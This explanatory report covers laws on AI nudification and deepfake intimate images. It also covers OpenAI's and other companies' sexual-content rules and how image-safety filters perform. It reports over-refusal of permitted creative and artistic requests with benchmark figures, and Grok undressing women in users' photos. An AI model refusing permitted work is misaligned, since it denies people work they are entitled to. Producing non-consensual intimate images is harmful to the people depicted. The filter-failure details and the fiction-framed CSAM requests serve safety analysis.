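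Shultz and colleagues also note that small sites, often based outside the EU, host most of this material, while Europe's strictest duties apply to the largest platforms. The Commission seems to share this concern. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google's and Apple's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping people from reaching nudification apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027. A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but operators who ignored the deadline probably won't withdraw their sites voluntarily.

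### Bikinis

In many of the pictures that caused the outrage, women who had been fully dressed in the original photograph appeared in bikinis or underwear, not nude.

The Take It Down Act doesn't apply to a picture of someone in a bikini unless it shows sexual conduct, because the bikini covers the relevant parts of the body. The European ban also excludes partial nudity if no intimate parts are visible, but exposed buttocks count as intimate, so the outcome could depend on the cut of the bikini. English law is broader and treats someone as in an intimate state if only underwear covers their genitals, buttocks or breasts. Prosecutors could reasonably argue that this includes a bikini, since it covers about as much as underwear.

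It would be odd for a provider to follow these distinctions. The woman objects to a stranger undressing her for an audience, and her objection is only moderately weaker if he stopped at a bikini. xAI seems to have accepted this in January, when it promised to stop people from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothes. Virginia disputes whether it kept the promise, but the rule is a good one. It will sometimes frustrate a customer who wants to see how swimwear would look on her, and the European preamble mentions try-on apps as a legitimate use. A shop can deal with that by confirming that the customer is the person in the photograph.

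### Satire of public figures

In July 2025 the television comedy *South Park* broadcast a photorealistic but plainly absurd deepfake of a naked Donald Trump. It was obviously political satire and obviously made without his consent.

The makers have several defences under American law. The image is so absurd that a reasonable viewer would be unlikely to think it was authentic. They could also argue that it dealt with a matter of public concern. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a magazine's crude parody advertisement about a famous preacher having sex with his mother, which nobody could reasonably have taken as fact.

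The European ban has no exception for satire, and it covers a credible likeness even in an absurd setting. A comedian who wanted a realistic nude of a president would need his consent, which would undermine the satire. This is a real but small loss, because satirists can still draw the president naked or use a realistic picture that shows no intimate parts.

A public-interest exception would be harder for an image-model provider to apply than for a court. A judge knows where the picture appeared and what came with it. A provider would have to decide whether a user who asked for a nude of a female minister was making a political point, and the study of the European Parliament suggests that most such users are not. The better policy is to refuse realistic nudes of politicians and allow caricature.

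### Lookalikes and accidental resemblance

If a user asks for an explicit picture of a film star and the model gets her nose wrong, the European preamble still covers the image, because a depiction can be realistic without fully matching the person's appearance. Under the American Act, she must be identifiable by her face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic, and a caption with her name would make that easy to establish.

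A user may name nobody and still get an invented woman who happens to look like a real dental nurse in Leeds. The European rules on users exclude accidental generation, and an English prosecutor would have to prove intention. A provider can't check every output against everyone's face, and it shouldn't try, because the database it would need would invade privacy more than the occasional resemblance does. It should respond once the nurse complains. If the user then posts the picture under her name, nobody can still rely on the resemblance being accidental.

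Lookalikes who consent are a harder problem. A woman who closely resembles a film star might verify her identity, approve an explicit picture of herself, and sell it to people who think it shows the star. In *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984), a New York court stopped an advertisement that used a lookalike of Jacqueline Onassis, although the model had agreed to appear. The court's reasoning carries over well to explicit images. A lookalike can consent to the use of her own face, but not to the impression that it belongs to someone else, so a provider should check the name, hairstyle and costume as well as the identity document.

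### The user's own photograph

Adults are free to make nude pictures of themselves, and the American Act expressly exempts people who publish such pictures of themselves. But a user who tells a provider "this is my photograph" may mean a photograph of the user or one the user took of a former girlfriend, so owning the file doesn't prove that the person shown consented.

Age matters even more here. A 15-year-old who uploads a selfie may be entirely willing, but no child can consent to a sexual image of themselves, and the result would be a morphed sexual image of a real child. A tool for sexual self-portraits therefore has to establish both that the user is the person in the photograph and that this person is an adult. Matching the face to the account would confirm a teenager's identity without showing that they are underage.

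### Proving the age and consent of filmed performers

The pornography industry has had to prove its performers' ages for decades. Under section 2257 of Title 18 of the US Code, anyone who produces images of actual sexual conduct must inspect each performer's identity document, record their name, date of birth and any aliases, and keep the records available for inspectors. The material must carry a statement of where the records are kept.

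This system verifies age, but consent is covered only by contracts. It also fits image models badly. The law's definition of producing includes making a "computer-manipulated image of an actual human being", so it arguably applies to someone who puts a real face onto a real pornographic film. But a wholly generated picture records no actual sexual conduct, and if it shows no real person, there is no one whose age the producer could verify.

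Payment companies have gone further on consent than Congress did. Since October 2021, Mastercard has required banks that serve adult websites to make sure those sites hold documented consent and proof of age and identity for everyone depicted. The sites must also review material before publication and let anyone depicted ask for its removal. A payment company's rules are harder to ignore than a foreign regulator's because the payment company processes the business's income.

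Britain's 2026 Act gives ministers powers to require pornography sites to check that performers are adults who consented. How well this works will depend on the regulations. A signed form is easy to demand, but it is also easy to forge, and a performer under pressure may sign one. A site would get much better evidence by contacting the performer directly, without the producer present, and telling her how to withdraw consent.

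### Checking consent to a likeness

The European preamble expects services built for intimate images to have proof of the depicted person's consent, but it doesn't prescribe a method. One workable arrangement would have four steps:

1. The person depicted opens her own account, shows an identity document that proves she is an adult, and records a live video so that the service can match her face to the document and to the photographs.
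2. She sets limits on who may use her likeness and how explicit the pictures may be.
3. If someone else requests a picture, she sees the request, and then the result, before that person receives anything.
4. The service records what she approved, and she can withdraw permission from the same account.

The third step will irritate users, but it or something close to it is needed to meet the European rule that consent must be specific. When a user is making pictures of herself, her request can serve as approval, so the step is unnecessary.

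Parts of such a consent system already exist. OpenAI's Sora video app, launched in September 2025, had people record themselves before others could put them in videos. They could choose who could use their likeness, withdraw that permission later and remove videos that included them. Sora used these controls for non-sexual videos, and mistakes with sexual ones would harm the person far more.

Film practice is least helpful as a guide to withdrawing consent. Under the actors' agreement, a performer can change her mind about a nude scene before it is shot, but can't withdraw consent for film already shot. That protects everyone else who worked on the production. A generated picture has no crew and costs almost nothing to make, so there is little reason to hold the person depicted to their consent. European data protection law lets people withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be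 as easy as giving it, though withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful.

The service could block new pictures, delete her reference photographs, remove stored results from other users' accounts and keep digital fingerprints of the files to block people from uploading them again. It could not recall a picture that someone had already downloaded, and she should know that before she agrees. A service could reduce the risk by letting other people view the pictures only inside the app, although they could still photograph the screen.

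The video check can also miss coercion, because a violent partner could be standing behind the camera while the software confirms the woman's face. The service would also hold identity documents, face scans and sexual images of the same people, which is a very dangerous combination. It could delete the documents after checking them and keep only proof of the check, but it would still need a way to recognise each person's face.

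Most general-purpose providers will therefore reasonably refuse all sexual images of real people. Virginia states in its lawsuit that most major developers already designed their products not to produce sexualised images. A specialist service might find the checks worthwhile, but no company has a good argument for offering such images without paying for them.

### Free-speech objections

These laws mostly rely on harms other than invasion of privacy, so the doubt about whether a fabricated picture invades anyone's privacy matters less. It is also hard to say what idea a user can't express if he can't digitally undress a classmate.

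The stronger objection is to the 48-hour rule. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves up an unlawful image, but the Act protects it if it removes a lawful one in good faith. Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that people would use false requests to remove journalism, satire and legal pornography. Trump strengthened their case in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself because nobody was treated worse online.

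The Take It Down Act's fast removal process is easy to justify because copies spread within hours, but its lack of any remedy for mistakes is harder to justify. American copyright law also makes platforms remove material on request, but unlike the Act, it lets uploaders contest requests and makes people liable for knowingly false ones. Congress could add a penalty for knowingly false requests and a quick human review of contested images, which would stay offline during the review.

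The European Union answers the free-expression objection in the preamble to its ban. It says the ban is narrow because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, allows anything they consent to, and requires general-purpose providers to take only reasonable measures. This argument is mostly persuasive, although some satire will be lost. But "reasonable" is vague for a rule that carries a fine of up to 7% of turnover, and a cautious company will block some lawful nudes.

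Others object to how the EU introduced the ban. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital-rights groups, accepts that the harms are real but complains that lawmakers rushed the ban and inserted it into an unrelated simplification package, when the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule when it had not finished enforcing the existing ones against X. She is right that the Digital Services Act could have dealt with much of what happened on X, but it would have done little about a nudification app that belongs to no large platform. EDRi points out that the new ban also leaves a gap, because companies in the EU can still export AI systems that they are banned from selling at home.

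## OpenAI's rules on erotica and explicit images

A rule against sexual images of real people is fairly easy to defend. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has found it much harder to decide what sexual stories and pictures adults may ask for when the people in them are fictional. Since 2024 it has loosened its written rules on erotica, promised an erotic mode for adults, limited that mode to text and then shelved it.

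### What OpenAI changed in February 2025

Most of OpenAI's rules are in the Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, and the usage policies, which set out what customers may not do with them.

In its original Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI instructed the model not to serve "Not Safe For Work" content. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*, this meant anything out of place in a professional conversation, such as erotica or extreme gore. OpenAI added that it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such material in "age-appropriate contexts". TechSpot's *OpenAI considers letting users create AI-generated porn* reported that Joanne Jang, who worked on the document, ruled out deepfakes and anything potentially illegal.

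The version of 12 February 2025 contained a sentence that people have quoted ever since: "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited." It appears, for example, in an article by Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*. Some readers concluded that OpenAI now allowed every other kind of sexual content. Broken House Company's *OpenAI's controversial shift toward adult content* (2025) made that claim outright. But "prohibited" was only the strictest of three classes, which Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, summarised:

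| Class | Examples | May the model write it? | May it transform what a user supplies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | No | No |
| Restricted | Hazardous information, sensitive personal data | No | Yes |
| Sensitive | Erotica, gore | In appropriate contexts | Yes |

Transforming here means something like translating or summarising. A novelist who wants help with a sex scene she has already drafted has a strong case under these rules because she supplies both the text and a creative context, unlike someone who types a one-line request for pornography. Mowshowitz lists all three classes under the platform rules, which outrank instructions from developers and users. Users could therefore give the model context, but they couldn't tell it to ignore the rule.

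### The adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and would let verified adults use ChatGPT for erotica. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI planned to release the feature at the start of 2026 but postponed it several times. By March the plan covered only text.

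OpenAI went ahead with this work despite warnings from its council on wellbeing and AI. All eight members reportedly thought that AI erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that underage users would almost certainly get access to it. One member said OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach", citing people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT. PoweredByAI's *OpenAI abandons yet another side quest* (2026) reports that the member said this in a heated meeting with executives in January.

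At one point, OpenAI's age-prediction system was mistaking minors for adults about 12% of the time. With roughly 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, up to 12 million could have passed as adults. Engadget wrote that millions of minors would have been "accessing erotic chats", which assumes that most minors who could get access would try. But even if only one in ten tried, that would be more than a million children. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. That is a poor answer, because Altman had promised erotica to *verified* adults. Age prediction with that error rate is a much weaker check than the one the Supreme Court upheld in *Paxton*.

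There was less evidence on emotional dependence. Tragic cases show that some people become dangerously attached to a chatbot, but not whether erotica makes this more common. OpenAI later gave a similar reason for putting the adult mode on hold indefinitely. It confirmed the pause to the Financial Times in late March 2026, and Android Authority reported that it wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

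Other pressures probably mattered at least as much. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes opposition from all three groups. TechSpot links the investors' worries to the Grok episode and lawsuits over users' suicides, and notes that OpenAI was dropping what it called "side quests" to focus on business customers. OpenAI closed its Sora video app the same week. The advisers had warned OpenAI by January, but it was still developing the feature in March, so their objections alone evidently didn't stop it.

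Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that in September 2026 ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica, and its adult-content option still had no launch date. OpenAI had instead focused on a stricter version for teenagers. It began releasing this version in August and tries to enrol young users automatically, according to Bonifacic's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (2026). Its restrictions include tighter limits on explicit sexual content.

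*OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) calls this an admission that OpenAI knowingly serves harmful features to adults. That may be a fair criticism of some features, but it doesn't apply to sexual content. A film board can rate *Irréversible* 18 without admitting that the film harms adults.

Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, tested the teen version of ChatGPT and found that it failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that guardrails OpenAI had promised were not working. The group did not test an adult mode, but such a mode would be safe only if OpenAI could recognise teenagers and reliably withhold material from them. The findings are a reason to doubt that it can reliably withhold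 the material.

### Why text and not pictures?

OpenAI's spokesperson described the planned feature as capable of smut rather than pornography, which distinguishes text from pictures. There are good reasons for that distinction, but the description doesn't give one. The Model Spec's three classes don't either, because they sort material by what it contains.

The best argument for restricting images more than text concerns real people. A photorealistic picture of a named colleague can deceive everyone she works with, whereas an erotic story about her may be cruel and may amount to harassment, but nobody will mistake it for a recording. The Take It Down Act, the English offences on intimate images and Britain's new pornography offences all apply to pictures, not prose. A company that allows only text avoids most of the legal risk and doesn't have to tell invented faces from real ones.

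Age is also easier to control in a story. The model describes a character in words, which a classifier can check. An image model may draw someone who looks younger than the prompt specified.

An image model that draws explicit sex well can also draw forbidden images, so the company has to rely on filters to block them. OpenAI's filters missed a few in its own tests. Language models also learn to write sex scenes and depend on safeguards, but a forbidden image that gets through usually does more damage than forbidden text.

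All of these reasons are strongest for photorealistic pictures. They give OpenAI little ground for refusing an image that is clearly a painting of two fictional middle-aged lovers.

They also have almost nothing to do with what the advisers feared. People become attached to a chatbot because it answers them, remembers them and seems to care, and a still picture does none of these things. OpenAI's text-only plan excluded the material most likely to hurt people outside the conversation but kept the material most likely to affect the user. Someone mainly worried about dependence might have allowed drawn nudes but no erotic conversation. The distinction between text and images is a sound way to protect the people depicted, but it doesn't address the council's concern about dependence.

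### The rules in force now

OpenAI's latest usage policies took effect on 20 November 2026. The company's summary of the changes, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), mentions clearer protections for children and teenagers but does not mention sexual content for adults.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers to use its services for "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content". The October 2025 version used the same words. The list of prohibited uses does not include erotica or pornography about consenting adults.

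It is unclear whether "sexual violence" includes a fictional scene of it. The same list forbids using the services for "terrorism or violence", and hardly anyone would read that as a ban on war novels. If "sexual violence" is read the same way, the screenwriter who wants a still from an assault scene isn't breaking the rule, because she is depicting violence, not committing or promoting it. But the other half of the phrase is plainly about content, so a cautious moderator could read the whole phrase that way. The Model Spec's approach to sensitive material favours the screenwriter if the model believes the image is for a film.

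OpenAI has since tried to make its models better at using that kind of evidence. It rewrote the Spec on 29 October 2026, adding a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This could help a novelist who has spent months on one manuscript in ChatGPT, or count against a user whose earlier requests were all about the same classmate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the red lines unchanged and the document similar in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 classes are probably still a good guide.

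OpenAI has two overlapping rules on depicting real people. Its usage policies forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are stricter and forbid users who supply images or videos from reproducing anyone's likeness without "express consent and all necessary rights". A realistic nude made from a stranger's photograph breaks both rules. Taken literally, the service terms also forbid a harmless caricature of a president based on a press photograph, which seems far too broad. Neither document explains how a user would prove consent.

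Only the rules on minors have no exception for fiction or art. The usage policies prohibit CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated", any other sexualising of children, and sexual role-play involving minors. The February 2025 Spec also barred transforming such content, so a translator of a published literary novel could not get help with a sexual scene involving a child, even though *Miller* might well protect the novel from an obscenity charge. This is a loss for the translator, but she can translate the passage herself, and a company that helped her would have to judge whether everyone else who claimed to be translating was sincere.

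OpenAI can grant approved partners case-by-case exceptions to "certain restrictions". It doesn't list which, but its example concerns national security and law enforcement. In 2025 it said that American law prevents even its own testers from using CSAM, real or simulated, to check its safeguards. That reading is cautious, because *Ashcroft* protected some synthetic images, but a company would be foolish to test the law's limits.

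### When users call it fiction

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users present requests for sexual material about minors as stories or role-play. OpenAI treats these requests as violations and bans the accounts. It also reports users to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children when apparent child sexual abuse material is involved. Human experts review material only after a classifier flags it.

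OpenAI's rule against sexualising children covers fictional children too, so calling a text fiction doesn't exempt it. This means OpenAI doesn't have to judge whether a user is really a novelist. Writers can still discuss a character's abuse or write about its aftermath, as long as the text doesn't sexualise the child.

OpenAI seems to have softened the penalty for at least some of these requests. In 2025 it said it immediately banned accounts over CSAM, including requests for it. Since 16 November 2026, a user who asks ChatGPT for material that sexualises children may see a warning and a referral to specialist support, and lose access for 24 hours. Repeat offenders risk permanent removal, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). A graded penalty gives some dangerous people another chance, but it might also get help to someone who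 hasn't yet hurt a child, and it does much less damage when the classifier misreads an innocent request.

On the same day, OpenAI released a tool that looks for previously unknown abuse images. In early tests with partner companies, it flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones, and a flagged image was twice as likely to be abusive. The second result follows from the first, since cutting total flags by 48% while the number of correct flags stays the same nearly doubles the correct share. Reviewers would spend less time on harmless images, but the figures don't show how many abusive images the tool misses.

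### Refusing what the policy allows

Writers and artists have the opposite complaint, that ChatGPT refuses too much. According to Broken House Company, many users found after February 2025 that it still refused material that the new Spec seemed to permit. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", in a statement quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

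Some of these complaints are justified, and some rest on the misreading of "prohibited". ChatGPT is over-refusing if it won't edit a sex scene between two adults in a novel, because the Spec allows both the context and the edit. If it refuses a request for pornography with no other context, it is following the Spec as written. Complaints posted online rarely include enough of the conversation to tell which happened, and they can't establish how common either is.

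The rules on explicit images are more confusing. The usage policies don't ban them, but that doesn't mean OpenAI's tools will make them. OpenAI would help its customers by stating that its image tools don't make pornography, if that is its rule, and by explaining what an artist can expect when asking for a nude. Users can appeal if they think OpenAI has enforced its policies wrongly. This is valuable to someone who has lost an account, but a painter whose life study was blocked is more likely to reword the request or use another product.

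### Other companies' image rules

Other companies set different limits. The table compares Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024, Midjourney's community guidelines as they stood in 2025 and Stability AI's 2025 policy. For xAI, it combines the company's acceptable-use policy of January 2025 with what Elon Musk and the company said in January 2026. Companies revise these rules often, so any of them may have changed since.

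| | Nudity | Explicit invented adults | Real people | Sexual violence | Apparent minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Depends on purpose | Banned if made for pornography or sexual gratification | Non-consensual intimate images banned | Banned if sexually explicit | Child sexual abuse and exploitation banned |
| Midjourney | Banned | Banned | Banned, like all nudity | Banned as adult content | Sexualised minors banned, real or generated |
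| Stability AI | Not named in its ban on sexual acts | Banned | Sexual acts banned, whoever is shown | Banned | Sexual acts banned, whoever is shown |
| xAI | Upper body only, invented adults only | Beyond the R-rated standard Musk described | Pornographic likenesses banned; edits into revealing clothes barred | Not covered by Musk's statement | Sexualising children banned |

Midjourney's rule is the easiest to apply, because a reviewer only has to check whether someone is naked. It also restricts artists the most, because it bans life studies as well as pornography. Google reserves the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work. This gives artists more freedom, but someone then has to judge what the user really wants the picture for.

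xAI's rule depends on telling real people from invented ones, and the company has the worst record of the four on doing so. Its ban on pornographic likenesses was already in force when X users had Grok undress women in their photographs. Many of those pictures stopped at a bikini, so xAI could have enforced the ban perfectly and still produced them.

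## How well image filters read context

Google's exceptions for art and OpenAI's allowance for creative contexts help a painter or screenwriter only if the software that applies them can recognise the context. A large service usually runs several checks on each request, not all of which receive the same information.

### Four checks on one request

A screenwriter might spend an hour working on her script with a chatbot, then ask it for a still from the assault scene.

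A text classifier or a language model first checks her prompt, before there is any picture to judge.

The chatbot can also refuse. In ChatGPT's March 2025 image generator, the chat model could decline to start the image tool, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). This check has the most context of the four because its input includes the earlier conversation and any scenes the user drafted there.

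If the image model draws the picture, an image classifier scores the pixels. Engineers train a conventional classifier on thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The classifier never receives the policy behind those labels, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, so it infers the rule from the examples. This makes it fast and cheap to run, but the company must retrain it whenever the rule changes.

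Finally, a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, can compare the finished picture with a written policy, so the company can change a rule by editing the text. The drawback is that this takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI uses an internal model of this kind on generated images and videos, and in some launches safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing power.

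| Check | What it receives | What it can pick up | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt check | The request, sometimes with an uploaded picture | Names, stated ages, a claimed purpose | The finished picture |
| Chat model | The conversation so far | A project that developed over many messages | The finished picture |
| Image classifier | The finished picture | Nudity, sexual acts, blood | The story and the claimed purpose |
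| Policy-reading model | The picture, a written rule and, in some systems, the prompt | Whether the picture fits the wording of the rule | Whatever the company doesn't pass to it |

None of the four can verify the user's purpose, a depicted person's consent or what happens to the file later. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), for OpenAI's video model, describes some misuse as "more contextual" and needing further information. OpenAI relies partly on user reports and human reviewers for those cases.

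### What the checks catch

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports separate results for the prompt check and the image check. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts about sex, violence and other subjects that were designed to break its rules. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus was that 685 broke the rules. The image check alone would have caught 87.3% of those, and the prompt check alone 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1% and missed 27 images.

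Combining the two checks works well because they mostly fail on different pictures. The image check missed 87 of the 685 pictures, and the prompt check caught 60 of those, or 69%. Its rate was slightly higher, 78%, on the pictures the image check had caught.

OpenAI also tested a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about a request before generating an image. Before the checks, 6.7% of its images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode, because OpenAI had trained it to turn a forbidden request into a harmless picture. The checks caught only 87.5% of the remaining violations, perhaps because the training had already eliminated the obvious ones. Overall, about 99% of outputs were safe in both modes.

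*A Safety Report* describes Google's Nano Banana Pro as modifying prompts to produce safer images, while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 tends to either block a request or let it through. On the T2ISafety benchmark, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's.

Quietly softening an image is better than flatly refusing for many users, but it could make the victim in the screenwriter's scene look willing, which is the problem the BBFC found in the shortened *Straw Dogs*. If the system doesn't tell the screenwriter about the change, she may also blame her own wording.

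For sexual content alone, the share of test prompts that would have shown the user a forbidden image fell from 2.07% with Images 2.0 to 1.04% and 0.52% with the two Images 2.5 models. OpenAI reports that none of these differences is statistically significant. The percentages fit a test of just 193 prompts, in which case the three systems let through four, two and one forbidden images. OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, and its *Deployment safety* page already lists the system card.

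### Harmless requests that filters refuse

A filter that blocked every picture would get a perfect score on all of these tests. To measure wrongful refusals, testers have to send the model requests it should accept.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *OVERT*. They had a language model write 4,600 prompts that sound risky but are harmless, in nine categories, and turn some of them into 1,785 harmful counterparts. People checked samples of the harmless set and found that more than 92% of the prompts in each category were harmless. The team then ran 200 harmless prompts per category through leading image models and counted refusals. The table gives the results for sexual content.

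| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 68.0% | 100.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro (Black Forest Labs) | 62.0% | 99.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT | 36.5% | 100.0% |
| DALL-E 3 through the developer interface | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (Stability AI) | 7.5% | 16.5% |

Across all categories, models that handled harmful prompts more safely also refused more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.898). Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off, but there still seems to be plenty of room for improvement. In the table, DALL-E 3 refused about half as many harmless prompts as Imagen 3 and caught nearly as many harmful ones.

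The researchers kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse, so the set is difficult by design and these percentages don't show how often ordinary users met a refusal. "Harmless" also meant suitable for a general audience, which leaves out the invented couple and probably most of the screenwriter's film. All five systems are now old.

In the category of illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts but only 58.4% of the harmful ones, the opposite of what a filter that used context well would do. It refused a harmless prompt for a video-game scene about planning heroin smuggling but accepted the realistic counterpart, which left out the game.

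OpenAI measured over-refusal in its own 2025 tests, and the chat model did poorly. The table shows results for test conversations written by people, first with only the prompt and image checks and then with the chat model's refusals added.

| Subject | Checks in use | No unsafe output | No over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic content | Prompt and image checks | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| Erotic content | The same, plus chat refusals | 97.9% | 88.4% |
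| Violent, abusive or hateful imagery | Prompt and image checks | 91.4% | 91.7% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful imagery | The same, plus chat refusals | 95.2% | 79.5% |

The chat model had the most context, yet adding it made the system refuse many legitimate images, especially violent ones. OpenAI's policy at the time generally allowed violence in artistic, creative or fictional settings, so some of those refusals probably affected people like the screenwriter. The full system did much better on prompts that reflected everyday use, avoiding over-refusal 99.3% of the time.

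OpenAI reported that, for sexual content that used nobody's likeness, Sora 2's checks blocked 96.04% of unsafe videos and let through 96.20% of harmless ones. Its system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no comparable figure for harmless requests. This is a step backwards, because readers can't tell whether the newer systems became safer by classifying requests more accurately or by refusing more of them.

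Developers get a little more explanation than ChatGPT users do. A complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Moderation over-refusals on gpt-image-2 with moderation:low*, quotes an error message that gives the stage at which the image was blocked ("output") and the category ("sexual"). The developer can tell that the finished picture caused the problem, but not which part of it. On a Google forum, in *Non-NSFW fashion images blocked due to aggressive IMAGE_SAFETY filtering*, people who make swimwear and lingerie advertisements complain that ordinary product words now trigger blocks.

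### Paintings, medical pictures and skin colour

*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three nudity classifiers on paintings from the WikiArt collection. Two of the three wrongly flagged female nudes significantly more often than male ones. Works that all three classifiers flagged were no more explicit than works that all three passed, but they tended to place the body in the centre with fewer objects around it.

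That is a problem for art students, because a life study typically shows one body on an empty page. The difference between the sexes may come partly from training labels. Many platforms have treated a woman's bare chest as explicit and a man's as harmless, and a classifier trained on those decisions will apply the same distinction to museum art.

Image generators have been strict as well. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that one model moderated 83% of prompts for artistic nudity. That would not count as over-refusal at a provider that bans nudity, such as Midjourney.

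Medical pictures are also difficult to filter, because a drawing that teaches breast self-examination can show the same anatomy as a pornographic one. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines the "sexual" category in its free moderation tool as content "meant to arouse sexual excitement", with an exception for sex education and wellness. The tool therefore has to infer a picture's purpose from its style and any accompanying words. OpenAI gives the category a score of 0.950 out of 1 for text, but no score for images.

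According to the same document, the "sexual" category accepts images, but the category for sexual content involving minors accepts only text. A developer who relied on this tool alone for an image service would have no specific check for minors in the generated images.

There is even less evidence on skin colour. In 2025 OpenAI measured the skin tones of the people its model drew and found a wider range than DALL-E 3 had produced. It published no figures on whether its filters wrongly block images of dark-skinned people more or less often than images of light-skinned people. Buyers of CSAM classifiers also usually can't learn how error rates vary with skin tone, gender or age, or how well a product works on AI-made images, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. It counts fewer than five such classifiers on the market, so customers have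 little power to demand these figures.

### Can a model apply a written rule?

Google's ShieldGemma 2 is a small model that anyone can download. It takes one written policy and one image, and scores how likely the image is to break the policy.

The default rule on sexual content in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) forbids explicit or graphic sexual acts and gives "depictions of rape or sexual assault" as an example. The accompanying instructions tell the model not to interpret anything beyond the policy. An explicit still from the screenwriter's film would break the rule, however serious the film is.

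A company could write an exception for fiction. The sample rules in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a study of social media moderation, tell the model not to flag dark humour or fiction as a threat if there is no clear threatening intent. A similar exception for films wouldn't do much good with ShieldGemma 2, because Google's team designed it to judge a single image and not a conversation, so it wouldn't see the screenplay the image belongs to.

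Google tested the model on about 500 computer-generated images for each policy. In the sexual content test, 39% of the images broke the policy. The model caught 89.7% of those (recall), and 87.6% of its flags were correct (precision). OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, given the same policy, caught 97.7%, but only 68.3% of its flags were correct.

ShieldGemma 2 did much worse on UnsafeBench, an outside collection of images. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 88.6% to 64.2%, although the model still beat the others tested. The drop could be due to unfamiliar images or to a smaller share of violations, which makes high precision harder. A different definition of "sexual" can't explain it, because Google had relabelled the outside images to match its own policy.

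OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models also follow a written policy and can process a whole chat. Because they accept only text, they could judge the screenwriter's conversation but not her picture. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports their accuracy with several policies at once as 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller, compared with 52.2% for OpenAI's internal model.

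Strict scoring helps explain these very low figures. A model got credit for a text only if it applied every policy correctly. With five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each, independently, would score about 47%. On an older moderation test, both models had an F1 score of 82.9%.

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better than policy-reading models on complex risks, so a provider with a settled rule and plenty of examples should probably train one. Policy-reading models are more useful when a rule changes often or has many exceptions. They also produce a written explanation, which could help a reviewer, but OpenAI warns that it may include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy, so sending it to a user unchecked would be unwise.

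### Estimating age from a face

The rule that no sexualised figure may look like a child depends on age estimation. NIST, the US government's standards institute, tests age-estimation software on photographs of real people. In 2014 the best program had an average error of 4.3 years, and 67% of its estimates were within five years of the true age. By October 2024 the best program's average error was about 2.75 years on application and border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports that the best program for ages 13 to 16 had an average error of 1.88 years.

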